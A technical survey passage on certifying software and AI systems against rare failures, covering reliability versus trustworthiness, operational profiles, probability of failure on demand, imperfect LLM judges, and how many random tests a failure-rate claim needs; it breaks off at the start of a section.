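# Reliability and trustworthiness in certifying AI systems against rare failures

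## What reliability and trustworthiness mean for software and AI

Certification is a formal judgement that a system is fit for a stated use. A nuclear regulator makes such a judgement before an operator switches on new shutdown software, and a company or government body may have to make one about a language model that advises the public. The certifier has to ask how often the system will fail in use and whether it contains a serious flaw that nobody has found.

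Suppose a system with one fatal flaw passes a million tests. If the testers drew the cases at random from the situations the system will meet in use, and judged every outcome correctly, the certifier has good grounds to believe that failures are rare, probably no more than a few per million uses. But passing the tests doesn't show that the system has no fatal flaw. If only one use in a billion triggers the flaw, the million tests had about one chance in a thousand of exposing it. Over a billion uses, the system will still, more likely than not, fail at least once because of that flaw.

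Software engineers call the two questions reliability and trustworthiness. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) distinguishes between them. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure over a given amount of use under given conditions. Trustworthiness here means justified confidence that no catastrophic flaw remains after testing and review. In AI policy the word is broader and often includes fairness and privacy. Parnas and colleagues held that random testing can estimate reliability, but that trustworthiness usually needs mathematical analysis and inspection, meaning a systematic examination of a system's internal workings against its specification (a precise statement of its required behaviour).

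Fifteen years later, in the lecture *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (2005), Parnas still held that testing can assess reliability but is in most cases an impractical way to demonstrate trustworthiness. Programs have too many cases to test them all, and correct results on two neighbouring inputs do not guarantee a correct result between them. Programs also have memory, so unless the tester knows an upper limit on the number of internal states, one can always imagine a program that passes every test so far and fails the next. A claim that the tests were thorough therefore depends on some knowledge of the program's internals.

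### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what is required of it. A fault is a defect in the system that causes a failure when some input or condition triggers it. Use is counted in demands, where a demand is one complete occasion of use. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, count a change in the plant that should start a shutdown as one demand on an emergency shutdown system, and a whole mission as one demand on aircraft software.

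Ordinary software can have a failure rate even though it is deterministic, which some engineers have doubted. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a program that failed once on a particular input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault, but it is uncertain when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. Parnas made the same point in the lecture, saying that the randomness comes from the input data and the program only determines which inputs it handles correctly.

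This takes one line of mathematics. Let P(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then

PFD = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all possible demands.

Engineers call the procedure, person or model that decides each value of F(x) the oracle. The distribution P, extended to the conditions of use, is the operational profile. From this, Zhao (2026) concludes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two users of the same program can face different failure probabilities. Suppose a program mishandles exactly one type of request. If one office sends that request once in a thousand uses and another sends it once in a million, the PFD is one in a thousand for the first office and one in a million for the second.

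Daniels and Tudor (2022) dispute this reasoning in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The usual statistics treat each run as an independent trial with the same chance of failure (a Bernoulli process), but they argue that most software breaks this assumption because it carries memory from one run to the next. In their example, a program with a 16-bit counter works correctly 65,535 times, then the counter wraps round to zero and the next run is certain to fail. In another example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts up on 1 March 2016 and runs for 35,040 hours without failure before it breaks down.

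Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples violate the conditions for using the model. Littlewood and Strigini also objected, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. The conditions are strict. According to Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, the process must be of the assumed kind, the assessor must detect every failure and raise no false alarms, and future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Even one rare input that switches a program into its maintenance mode can invalidate the prediction if it is absent from the old records but occurs in the new use.

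Ladkin is logically right that 65,535 runs without a reset are not 65,535 independent trials. But much of the objection still holds in practice, because an assessor who has never looked inside the program may not know that it has a counter. Daniels and Tudor concede that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory.

A language model usually adds a second source of randomness because it produces text by sampling, so the same request can get a good answer once and a harmful one the next time. F(x) is then a probability between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1, and the sum above works as before. A single pass is weaker evidence than it would be for a deterministic program, which will handle a demand correctly again if it starts from the same state. A model that fails on one in a thousand samples for some prompt will pass a single test on that prompt 99.9 percent of the time. An engineer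 could restore determinism by fixing the random seed and counting it as part of the input, but users do not normally choose their seeds, and the operational profile would then have to cover them too.

### Why the number of faults is not a failure rate

Counting bugs is a poor way to judge software. The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams, who analysed problem reports on nine large IBM software products. According to Littlewood, Adams sorted faults into eight classes by how long a fault would take, on average, to show up. Faults in the slowest class took a mean of 60,000 months (5,000 years) of running to show up, and they made up about a third of all faults in each product. Faults in the fastest class took a mean of 19 months and made up about 1 percent or less.

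If the rates of separate faults add up, the table can also be used to estimate each class's share of failures. In the first of the nine products, 5,000-year faults made up 34 percent of all faults but would cause less than 1 percent of the failures. About two-thirds of the failures would come from the two classes with the highest failure rates per fault, which together held under 2 percent of the faults. Zhao gives a simpler example, in which removing a hundred 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that shows itself every five years lowers it by 0.2.

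Even specialists can mistake a share of faults for a share of failures. Ladkin (2005), who traces Adams's data to design errors that IBM customers reported from 1975 through 1980, inferred that statistical testing would find the faults behind at most two-thirds of a program's failures. But the two-thirds is a share of faults, and at the rates in Adams's table, the remaining third of faults causes far less than a third of the failures.

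For trustworthiness, though, these slow faults matter a good deal. Ten thousand installations would between them meet any given 5,000-year fault about twice a year, and nothing about a low rate makes the consequence mild. (The figures describe commercial software of the 1970s. The flaws of a neural network may be spread over a quite different range of rates.)

Testing therefore serves two purposes, which Zhao calls debug testing and acceptance testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures to find and remove the faults behind them, and so favours hard, odd or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, the tester treats the system as if it were already in service and asks whether the evidence supports a stated claim about risk. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor keeps returning to the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving examination.

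A suite of difficult cases can produce many failures without providing an estimate of how often users will encounter one, because the suite does not follow the operational profile. Zhao believes this is true of most AI benchmarks made up of hard tasks. Conversely, a representative sample of everyday use can support a good estimate of the failure rate but reveal very few new faults.

Parnas separates "wild" random testing, in which the tester picks inputs uniformly without knowing how the software will be used, from statistical random testing, in which the tester draws demands from the operational profile. Only statistical testing gives meaningful reliability figures, and they are only as good as the profile. Random tests can also find faults, particularly in cases that both the programmer and the test planner overlooked.

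Carelessly mixing the two purposes causes trouble because each repair changes the system under test. Littlewood points out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of unknown size, and that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. Repairs also improve reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove faults that hardly affected the failure rate.

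### The statistical and the perfectionist positions

Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions on what a certifier should ask for. On the "statistical" position, a claim about critical software must rest on inference from realistic testing or operation. The "perfectionist" instead wants convincing evidence that the software has no faults of the relevant kind, drawn from good development practice, document review, systematic testing and formal proof. The perfectionist's measure is the probability of perfection, which is the assessor's probability that the system contains no such faults. The assessor may count only faults that could cause a dangerous failure, so a "perfect" system can still have other faults.

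The appeal of the perfectionist position is clearest when a program will be used for a long time. A program that certainly has a fault and fails with probability θ on each demand will survive T independent demands with probability (1 − θ)^T, which approaches zero as T grows. Bertolino and Strigini worked this out for three cases: a reactor protection system that receives two demands a year for 30 years, a fleet of 400 airliners each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, and a car model with a million vehicles each making 300 trips a year for ten years.

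| System | Demands over its life | Chance of no failure if θ is 1 in 1,000 | If θ is 1 in 10 million | If θ is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | 0.94 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Airliner type | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.698 | 0.9964 |
| Car model | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

For the reactor system a modest failure rate is good enough. For the airliners even one failure in ten million flights leaves a 30 percent chance of at least one failure over the life of the type, and demonstrating a rate that low may already be infeasible. Now let the assessor give some probability p to perfection. The chance of survival becomes

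p + (1 − p)(1 − θ)^T,

and it can never fall below p, however long the period. With p at 0.9 and θ at one in a million, the airliner fleet has about a 90 percent chance of getting through its life without a failure. Without the credit for possible perfection the figure is 2.7 percent.

Civil aviation works largely on this basis. Its software standard, DO-178C, sets 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software and does not ask for a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that assurance work gives confidence that faults are rare, and from this the assessor infers that failures will be rare too. Daniels and Tudor, who argue for formal methods backed by testing, report that in nearly 30 years under this standard and its predecessor, nobody has ascribed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software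 that failed to implement its requirements.

However, they also list accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software met its requirements exactly but the requirements were unsafe.

The perfectionist position is hard to support because nobody can observe that a program is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini note that programs often turn out to contain bugs after very rigorous checking, and that a proof covers an abstract description of a program, not the machine that runs it. To estimate p, an assessor would need records of how often similar methods had left defects in similar programs, and in 1998 hardly anyone was collecting them. The statistician has trouble with the operational profile, because an assessor can seldom be sure that the test inputs resemble future use.

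A high value of p also does not indicate how badly the software will behave if it is faulty. Bertolino and Strigini recall that the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed it. They also recall that the first Space Shuttle software had a start-up fault with a probability above one in a hundred.

In the 2005 lecture, Parnas presents testing and inspection as complementary, and rejects the idea that inspection or verification could replace testing. Parnas recalls that safety-critical programs at the Darlington nuclear station still had serious errors after years of testing, but also says, "I would not trust an untested program!" In later slides on certification, *Keeping Things "As Simple As Possible, but Not Simpler"*, Parnas (2011) is just as blunt about the limits of inspection, saying that a certifier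 can honestly certify that a review followed the correct process, but not that it found every error. Ladkin and Littlewood reach much the same view from a statistical perspective. They write that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough for critical software, and that knowledge of its internal workings alone is rarely if ever enough.

### What changes with a learned model

All of this work assumed the system was a program people had written to meet stated requirements. Learned models, such as large language models, differ from such programs in ways that affect reliability and trustworthiness unequally.

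An AI system usually has no complete specification. A shutdown system must act when a reading crosses a limit, and an assessor can look up that limit. A chatbot's factual answer may be right or wrong, but, as Zhao observes, whether the tone of an email is acceptable depends partly on what the user wants. People can therefore dispute the value of F(x) for many demands. Until somebody settles what counts as a failure, neither a low failure rate nor perfection has a clear meaning, since a system can only be free of faults relative to some requirement.

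A neural network also has no program that reviewers can read. In the inspection method that Parnas taught, reviewers start from a precise specification, divide the code into a hierarchy of small parts, describe what each part does and compare the descriptions with the specification. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set in training, which do not divide into parts with a stated purpose. In the 2011 slides, Parnas advised certifiers to refuse badly structured software even if it happened to be correct. Under that rule, a certifier would have to refuse every large language model now in use.

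The range of inputs is also open-ended, since people can send a chatbot almost anything, in any wording and over several turns. A model may treat two requests differently even when they mean the same thing to a person. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changes of prompt format that preserved the meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Engineers of ordinary software could never safely assume that similar inputs would lead to similar results either, but they could often guarantee that certain inputs would be treated the same, as when a calculator ignores spaces, and a model comes without that guarantee.

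Zhao concludes that the traditional concepts of reliability should stay and that only the modelling becomes harder. That seems right for reliability, since the sum that defines PFD still applies once an assessor has fixed what counts as a demand and as a failure, and how people will use the system. Evidence for trustworthiness is harder to obtain, because inspection and proof both need a specification and a structure that somebody can examine. Bertolino and Strigini thought claims of perfection plausible mainly for very simple, heavily checked programs, and for narrow kinds of failure that a proof rules out. A general-purpose model as a whole fits neither description, but a small conventional program that limits what the model can do, for example by blocking payments above a fixed sum, might well fit the first.

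## Defining the failure and the operational profile

PFD has a value only once someone has specified what counts as a failure, what counts as one demand, and how often each kind of demand will arrive. The claim "The chatbot is safe enough" leaves all three unspecified, so no test result could contradict it.

Zhao gives an example of a claim that a test could contradict. A company plans to use a language model to answer customers' questions about disputed bills. The model can read an account summary and the company's policy documents, and it can recommend passing the case to a person, but it cannot change the account. The company will accept this version of the service only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5 percent. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account details, and telling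 a customer that the dispute is resolved when it is not.

The 2.5 percent limits how often the service may fail, and the 95 percent sets how strong the evidence has to be. In Zhao's illustration, the tests produce an estimated failure rate of 1.8 percent, with an upper bound of 2.9 percent. The company should not accept the service, because the results are still compatible with a true rate above 2.5 percent, although they do not prove that the rate is that high.

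### Which failure, and per what unit

When defining failure, the company also has to decide beforehand how to score a customer giving up halfway or the model passing every difficult case to a person. Zhao cites a comparison by Zhou and colleagues of three families of language models. The versions trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. A score that counts declining as a failure will favour those versions more than a score that counts only wrong answers.

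The definition of failure can also be too broad for the claim. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats every reply as a failure unless the judge labels it safe and coherent, so both gibberish and dangerous instructions count. That suits a company that wants a usable product, but a certifier who cares only about harm would need the rate for harmful replies alone, which may be much lower.

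The definition of failure sometimes makes little difference to the result. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 programming tasks. It solved 47.1 percent when only the first attempt counted and 49.4 percent when any of three attempts could pass. They also point out that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, or safe but unreliable if it often fails harmlessly. A certifier therefore needs a separate limit on the failure rate for each level of severity.

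The unit depends on how the system operates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and probability of failure on demand (PFD) for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor shutdown system. They suggest availability, the share of time the system is working, for an airline reservation system. A poorly chosen unit can hide the danger. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. In air traffic control, many short outages may be more dangerous than a few long ones, even if the total lost time is the same.

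For a language model, failures could be counted per reply, per conversation or per finished task. If each reply independently fails one time in 1,000, a conversation of ten replies contains a failure about one time in 100. In practice, an early mistake often affects later replies, which is a good reason to judge the conversation as a whole.

### Deriving a target from scale

The most often quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. At that rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure at about 0.1 for 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. This figure implies a total of about 100 million flying hours, or roughly nine hours a day for each aircraft. They do not consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

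The same arithmetic works for a chatbot. An assessor decides how many failures of a given severity would be tolerable over the whole period of use and divides that by the number of demands. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day will answer about 11 trillion in 30 years.

| Failures per query | Expected failures per day | Expected failures in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 11 billion |
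| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 110 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 110 trillion | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

Only the last row matches the aviation target. Most chatbot failures are far less serious than an air crash, and a million replies a day that give the wrong opening hours might be tolerable. But if some replies could help a user kill many people, the limit for those replies would have to be many orders of magnitude stricter than for ordinary mistakes.

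It also matters who bears the risk. Someone who sends 3,000 queries a year to a chatbot that fails once in a billion queries has about three chances in a million of meeting a failure that year, however many other people use it. That may be good enough if a failure hurts only the person who asked. If it can hurt strangers, the certifier has to consider the total risk from all users' queries.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe how to derive a target for a model from the target for the whole service. A team of specialists first looks for hazards by asking how each function might deviate from what its designers intended, using guide words such as "no" or "too much". The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to each accident,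 and works back from the tolerable probability of the accident to a limit for each component.

Suppose a harmful reply reaches the user only if a separate filter misses it, and the filter misses one in 100. A limit of one harmful reply in a billion for the service then becomes one in 10 million for the model. The one in 100 has to be the filter's miss rate on the harmful replies this model produces. If the filter tends to fail in the same cases as the model, most of the benefit disappears.

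Someone must still decide how much risk is tolerable, and Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators already use. British law requires operators to reduce risk until further reduction would not be reasonably practicable, and French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many learning systems, Dong and colleagues expect average human performance to become the standard, as in studies of whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers or a hundred times safer. This standard is harder to apply to a chatbot because there is seldom a record of how often people fail on the same mix of questions.

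### When the same request can succeed or fail

When a model's replies vary, the PFD sum uses θ(x), the probability that a fresh reply to input x is a failure, in place of a plain 1 or 0. But a profile rarely lists every possible wording of a request. It is more likely to contain an entry such as "asks why the bill went up", which customers can phrase in thousands of ways. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution, K(x | d), for how often users express demand d as the exact input x. The sum becomes

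PFD = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x | d) · θ(x),

where the inner sum runs over the ways of expressing one demand and the outer sum over the demands. Testing one standard wording of each request would give the right answer only if the model handled all the others equally well. The assessor must also avoid counting the variation twice. If the test inputs are real messages sampled from a log, they already contain it.

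Two models with the same PFD can fail in different ways. One might fail every time on 1 percent of requests, and the other might fail 1 percent of the time on every request. After a failure, repeating the request usually works with the second model but never with the first. The difference also affects testing, because a thousand replies to one prompt give an accurate estimate of θ(x) for that prompt but no information about other prompts.

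Broadwater measured this variation with about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories. Conventional scoring used three replies to each prompt at a temperature of zero, where temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Broadwater then sampled the same prompts repeatedly at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and found that models with similar conventional scores could have substantially different failure rates. This is good evidence that one or three replies are too few to characterise a model's response to a risky prompt. It does not give a PFD, because the benchmark contains equal numbers of prompts from each category and real users do not ask about each category equally often. A failure rate measured at a temperature of 0.8 also applies only to a service that runs at that temperature.

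### What an imperfect oracle does

Large tests of language models now often use another language model, called a judge, to decide which outputs are failures. If a system fails once in 100,000 demands and the judge wrongly flags one good output in 1,000, a million outputs will contain about 10 real failures, and the judge will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 10 failures, 99 percent of its alarms will be false and the measured failure rate will be about a hundred times too high.

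In general, if the judge catches a share r of the real failures (its recall) and wrongly flags a share f of the good outputs, and the true failure rate is θ, then

share flagged = r · θ + f · (1 − θ).

When failures are rare, most of the error comes from false alarms, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains for content that breaks a platform's rules. An assessor who knows the judge's detection rate r and false alarm rate f can calculate the true failure rate θ from the share of outputs flagged, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) leaves the flagged share uncorrected and adjusts the limit instead. It measures r and f on a small set of outputs with known correct labels, then converts a limit of α on the true failure rate into a limit of f + (r − f) · α on the share flagged.

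The adjustment works well for moderate limits but poorly for very small ones. With a recall of 90 percent and false alarms on 2 percent of good outputs, the billing company's limit of 2.5 percent becomes 4.2 percent. With the same recall and false alarms on one good output in 1,000, a limit of one in 100,000 becomes 0.1009 percent. A flawless system would have 0.1000 percent of its outputs flagged, so to tell the two apart, the assessor would need to know the false-alarm rate to within a fraction of 1 percent of its own value. An audit that found 10 false alarms in 10,000 good outputs would only narrow the rate to between about 0.05 and 0.18 percent.

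Having people check everything the judge flags is more practical, and in this example means checking about 1,010 outputs in a million. Many of the false alarms may be close calls. *Measuring the Prevalence* reports that experts who re-examined such cases typically found borderline material and rarely found anything plainly harmless.

Checking a judge's alarms does not reveal the failures it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a commercially used judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions, and estimated its recall at roughly 18 to 22 percent. If such a judge raised no false alarms and flagged 10 percent of cases, about half of all cases would be failures. If it flagged nothing, no correction could recover the true rate. Without human labels, a clean record sets no upper limit on the failure rate. If human labels showed that recall was 20 percent, an assessor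 could treat a million clean verdicts as equivalent to about 200,000 from a perfect judge.

A judge's recall may also vary with the type of failure and the group of users. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates failure rates with a model that lets judge errors differ between groups, and this improved on simpler methods in its experiments. Recall still needs to be measured even when a judge agrees well with other raters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that using judges with high scores on the standard measures of agreement could still lead to false positives in statistical tests. For most of these measures on rating-scale data, this risk was worst when agreement was high. Zhao adds that agreement between judges cannot expose a bias they share. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people also overlooked some of the models'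 errors, particularly on difficult questions.

### Building an operational profile

To build a profile, the assessor first divides use into groups. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (*More Agents, More Reliable?*, 2026) advise choosing groups in which the demands are about equally difficult, for instance by type of task or by how much evidence the system has to work with. For the billing service, Zhao suggests grouping demands by the customer's intention, language and circumstances, and by the conditions under which the service retrieves documents. The assessor must be able to assign a demand to a group from the input alone, because a log does not record the right answer.

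The next step is to count how often each group appears in a log of real use. The raw share is a poor estimate for rare groups, and it gives a group that happens to be absent from the log a frequency of exactly zero. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley published in 1996. It adds s imaginary demands to the log without saying which groups they belong to. If the log holds M demands, of which m belong to the group in question, the estimated frequency lies between

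m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s).

The lower figure assumes that none of the imaginary demands belong to the group, and the upper figure assumes that all of them do. Suppose a log of 1,000 billing conversations contains 12 about the account of someone who has died. With s set to 2, the estimated frequency is between 1.20 and 1.40 percent. For a kind of dispute that never appears in the log, it is between 0 and 0.2 percent. These bounds on the best estimate leave out ordinary sampling error. With 12 cases in 1,000, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.1 percent, so an assessor has to include both kinds of uncertainty in the final claim.

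Groups missing from the log can easily determine whether a strict claim succeeds. If nobody has tested such a group, the cautious assumption is that the system always fails on it, which here adds as much as 0.2 percentage points to the PFD. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 would then take a log of about 20,000 demands, even if the system never failed on any other group. Testing the missing group directly takes much less work. If the system failed on 1 percent of those cases, they would add at most 0.002 percentage points.

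That is one reason to test within groups and combine the results afterwards. If p is the frequency of each group in real use and θ is its failure rate, then PFD = Σ p · θ. Suppose the tester gives half of all tests to the 1.2 percent of conversations that concern a death, and finds a failure rate of 10 percent there and 0.5 percent elsewhere. The raw failure rate in the test set is 5.25 percent, but the weighted estimate for real use is about 0.6 percent. Reweighting lets the tester study rare cases closely without exaggerating their share of real use, but Zhao warns that it cannot make up for a group with no tests.

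Some data on the use of language models already exist. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT and to Clio, a tool that gathers statistics on what people do with AI while protecting their privacy. These describe very large populations, and a hospital or a tax office will have its own mix. Its own logs may be incomplete too, because privacy rules limit what it can keep and only some users give feedback. Where there is no log, the assessor can only state a plausible range of frequencies and show how the answer changes across it. (Use may also change after the tests, so a profile needs a date.)

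### The same model under different profiles

Zhao argued in November 2026 that, because an LLM's reliability depends on who uses it and for what, an assessment should produce a dated record for one version of the service rather than a permanent score for the model. HIP-LLM, a method from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, measures reliability over a stated number of future tasks. At a success rate of 87 percent per task, for instance, the chance of ten successes in a row is only about 25 percent.

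HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. It assumes that success rates within a domain are related, so ample data on one kind of coding can inform the estimate for another kind with little data. It uses a range of prior assumptions about the model's reliability, so it produces a range of estimates instead of the single estimate of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. It then weights the subdomains by the operational profile. The method covers only tasks that start in a fresh session, because memory of earlier tasks would violate its assumption of independence.

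GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2 percent on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 percent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the mix of the two tests, and weighting the raw scores in the same way gives these success rates:

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
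|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 87.3 percent | 89.4 percent |
| 51.7 percent | 72.4 percent | 86.9 percent |
| 90 percent | 58.8 percent | 84.6 percent |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than triples from the first row to the last, while Sonnet's rises by less than half. So the profile matters more when a model's failure rate varies more between groups. Whatever the mix of groups, the overall failure rate cannot be higher than the rate in the worst group. If that group meets the target, the assessor needs to know only that the groups cover all the expected use, not how common each one is.

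The example shows how the arithmetic works, but it is weaker evidence about the models. The profiles were hypothetical, and the baseline mix followed the sizes of the datasets. GPT-4o's low score is also odd, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0 percent on the same test. A problem with answer formats or scoring might explain part of the gap. The paper also describes Claude Haiku 3.5 as the least reliable of the four models on RACE-H, although its table gives Haiku the highest score.

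Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true reliability. With small samples, the true profile gave smaller errors than one copied from the dataset sizes. With ten times as much data, the copied profile happened to come closer, so the simulations do not show how much a good profile improves accuracy. In principle, though, running more tests cannot correct for wrong weights in the profile.

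### Several models and a vote

Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems in which several models work together. Their system looks up the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for a chemical. For the step that reads the statements from an image of the agency's web page, they gave the same page to three different models and kept every statement that at least two reported. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly.

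The researchers ran nine substances through each model ten times, for a total of 270 runs, and excluded three runs because of server errors. Two of the substances had a single hazard statement and seven had several. The researchers chose the profile's weights for these groups, 20 and 80 percent, without a usage log. No model failed on the substances with a single statement.

| System | Failures on substances with several statements | Estimated PFD under the chosen profile |
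|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7 percent |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2 percent |
| Vote, as observed | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0 percent |

Voting was clearly better than either of the weaker models alone, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. If Gemini and Qwen fail independently at their observed rates, both will fail on about 4 percent of the harder substances (0.10 × 0.43), and the calculation counts each of these as a failure of the vote.

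The program that counts the votes can fail too. If v is its failure probability and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) · Φ,

which can never be lower than v, however many models take part. At v = 5 percent, the estimate for the vote rises to between 8.3 and 10.8 percent, and most of the advantage over Gemini disappears. The single failure in the observed votes also came from the way the system combined answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, one of the two remaining models left out a statement, and the system had no majority for it.

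The evidence for any ranking is weak because ten runs on the same substance are not ten independent demands. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the estimated range widened to 0.4 to 33.5 percent for GPT-5-mini and 4.8 to 40.7 percent for the vote. Nine substances are therefore too few to show whether voting beats the best model. The groups also depend on the number of statements in the official record, so nobody could sort a log of new requests into them without looking up the answers.

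### Image classifiers and small changes in the input

An image classifier can label a picture correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes too slight for a person to notice. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes this weakness in the failure rate by dividing all possible inputs into tiny cells. For each cell, the method estimates how often real inputs will fall there and samples points to estimate how often the classifier gets them wrong. It then multiplies the two estimates and adds up the results for all the cells.

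Small cells help with the oracle problem. In the image datasets researchers have examined, pictures of different classes are always at least a certain distance apart. If the cells are small enough compared with that distance, every point in a cell should have the same correct label, so one labelled picture can serve as the oracle for its close neighbours.

| Task | Error on the ordinary test set | Estimated failure rate |
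|---|---|---|
| Points on a square, two classes | 1.80 percent | 0.49 percent |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35 percent | 3.65 percent |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53 percent | 23.44 percent |

For the two image tasks, the estimates are higher than the test error because they include slightly altered versions of the pictures. But Zhao and colleagues assumed that every small alteration within a cell is equally likely, and real cameras do not produce such noise. The 23 percent is therefore a failure rate for photographs with random pixel changes, which may differ greatly from what users send. They also could not check every cell, so they examined the 170,000 most heavily weighted cells for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, and gave no margin of error.

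The result for the points on a square raises a different doubt, because the new estimate is less than a third of the ordinary test error. The method assumes that the available data follow the profile. If the test points also follow it, both figures estimate the same failure rate. One possible cause of the gap is how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label, so a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong counts as correct. The upper confidence bound, 0.4899 percent, is only just above the estimate, so it does not allow for this kind of error.

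In the longer version, Dong and colleagues sample a limited number of cells at random, which lets them calculate a margin of error for images as well. They treat the uncertainty about each cell's frequency as negligible in this calculation, although they acknowledge that training data are often deliberately balanced across classes rather than matched to the mix of classes the classifier will be used on.

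## How many random tests a failure-rate claim needs

To estimate a failure rate, an assessor first establishes what counts as a failure, what counts as a demand and how often each kind of demand arrives, then draws demands at random and counts the failures. The number of tests needed depends mostly on how low a rate the assessor wants to claim. It does not depend on the system's size or complexity.

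### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails on one demand in h. It passes a randomly drawn test with probability 1 − 1/h. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the system passes N tests in a row with probability

M = (1 − 1/h)^N.

Parnas describes M as the chance that a marginal product, one whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, passes the tests. When h is 1,000, such a product passes 500 tests 61 percent of the time, 1,000 tests 37 percent of the time and 5,000 tests only 0.67 percent of the time. So 1,000 tests without a failure are poor evidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, while 5,000 are good evidence.

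To find the number of tests for a given confidence, the assessor sets M to the acceptable risk of error and solves for N. For 95 percent confidence the risk is 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/h). When h is large, ln(1 − 1/h) is very close to −1/h, and since ln 20 is 3.00, N is about 3h. For 99 percent confidence, ln 100, or 4.61, replaces ln 20, so N is about 4.6h. When h is 1,000, the exact answers are 2,995 and 4,603 tests.

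The 95 percent refers to the test procedure. A system whose failure probability is at or above the limit would pass this many tests at most one time in 20. The chance that this particular system is below the limit also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent. An assessor who starts out treating every possible failure probability as equally likely will put it at almost exactly 95 percent.

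Good systems can also fail this procedure. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3h tests without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance. A developer who wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs a system that fails far less often than the limit allows.

### What one failure does to the bound

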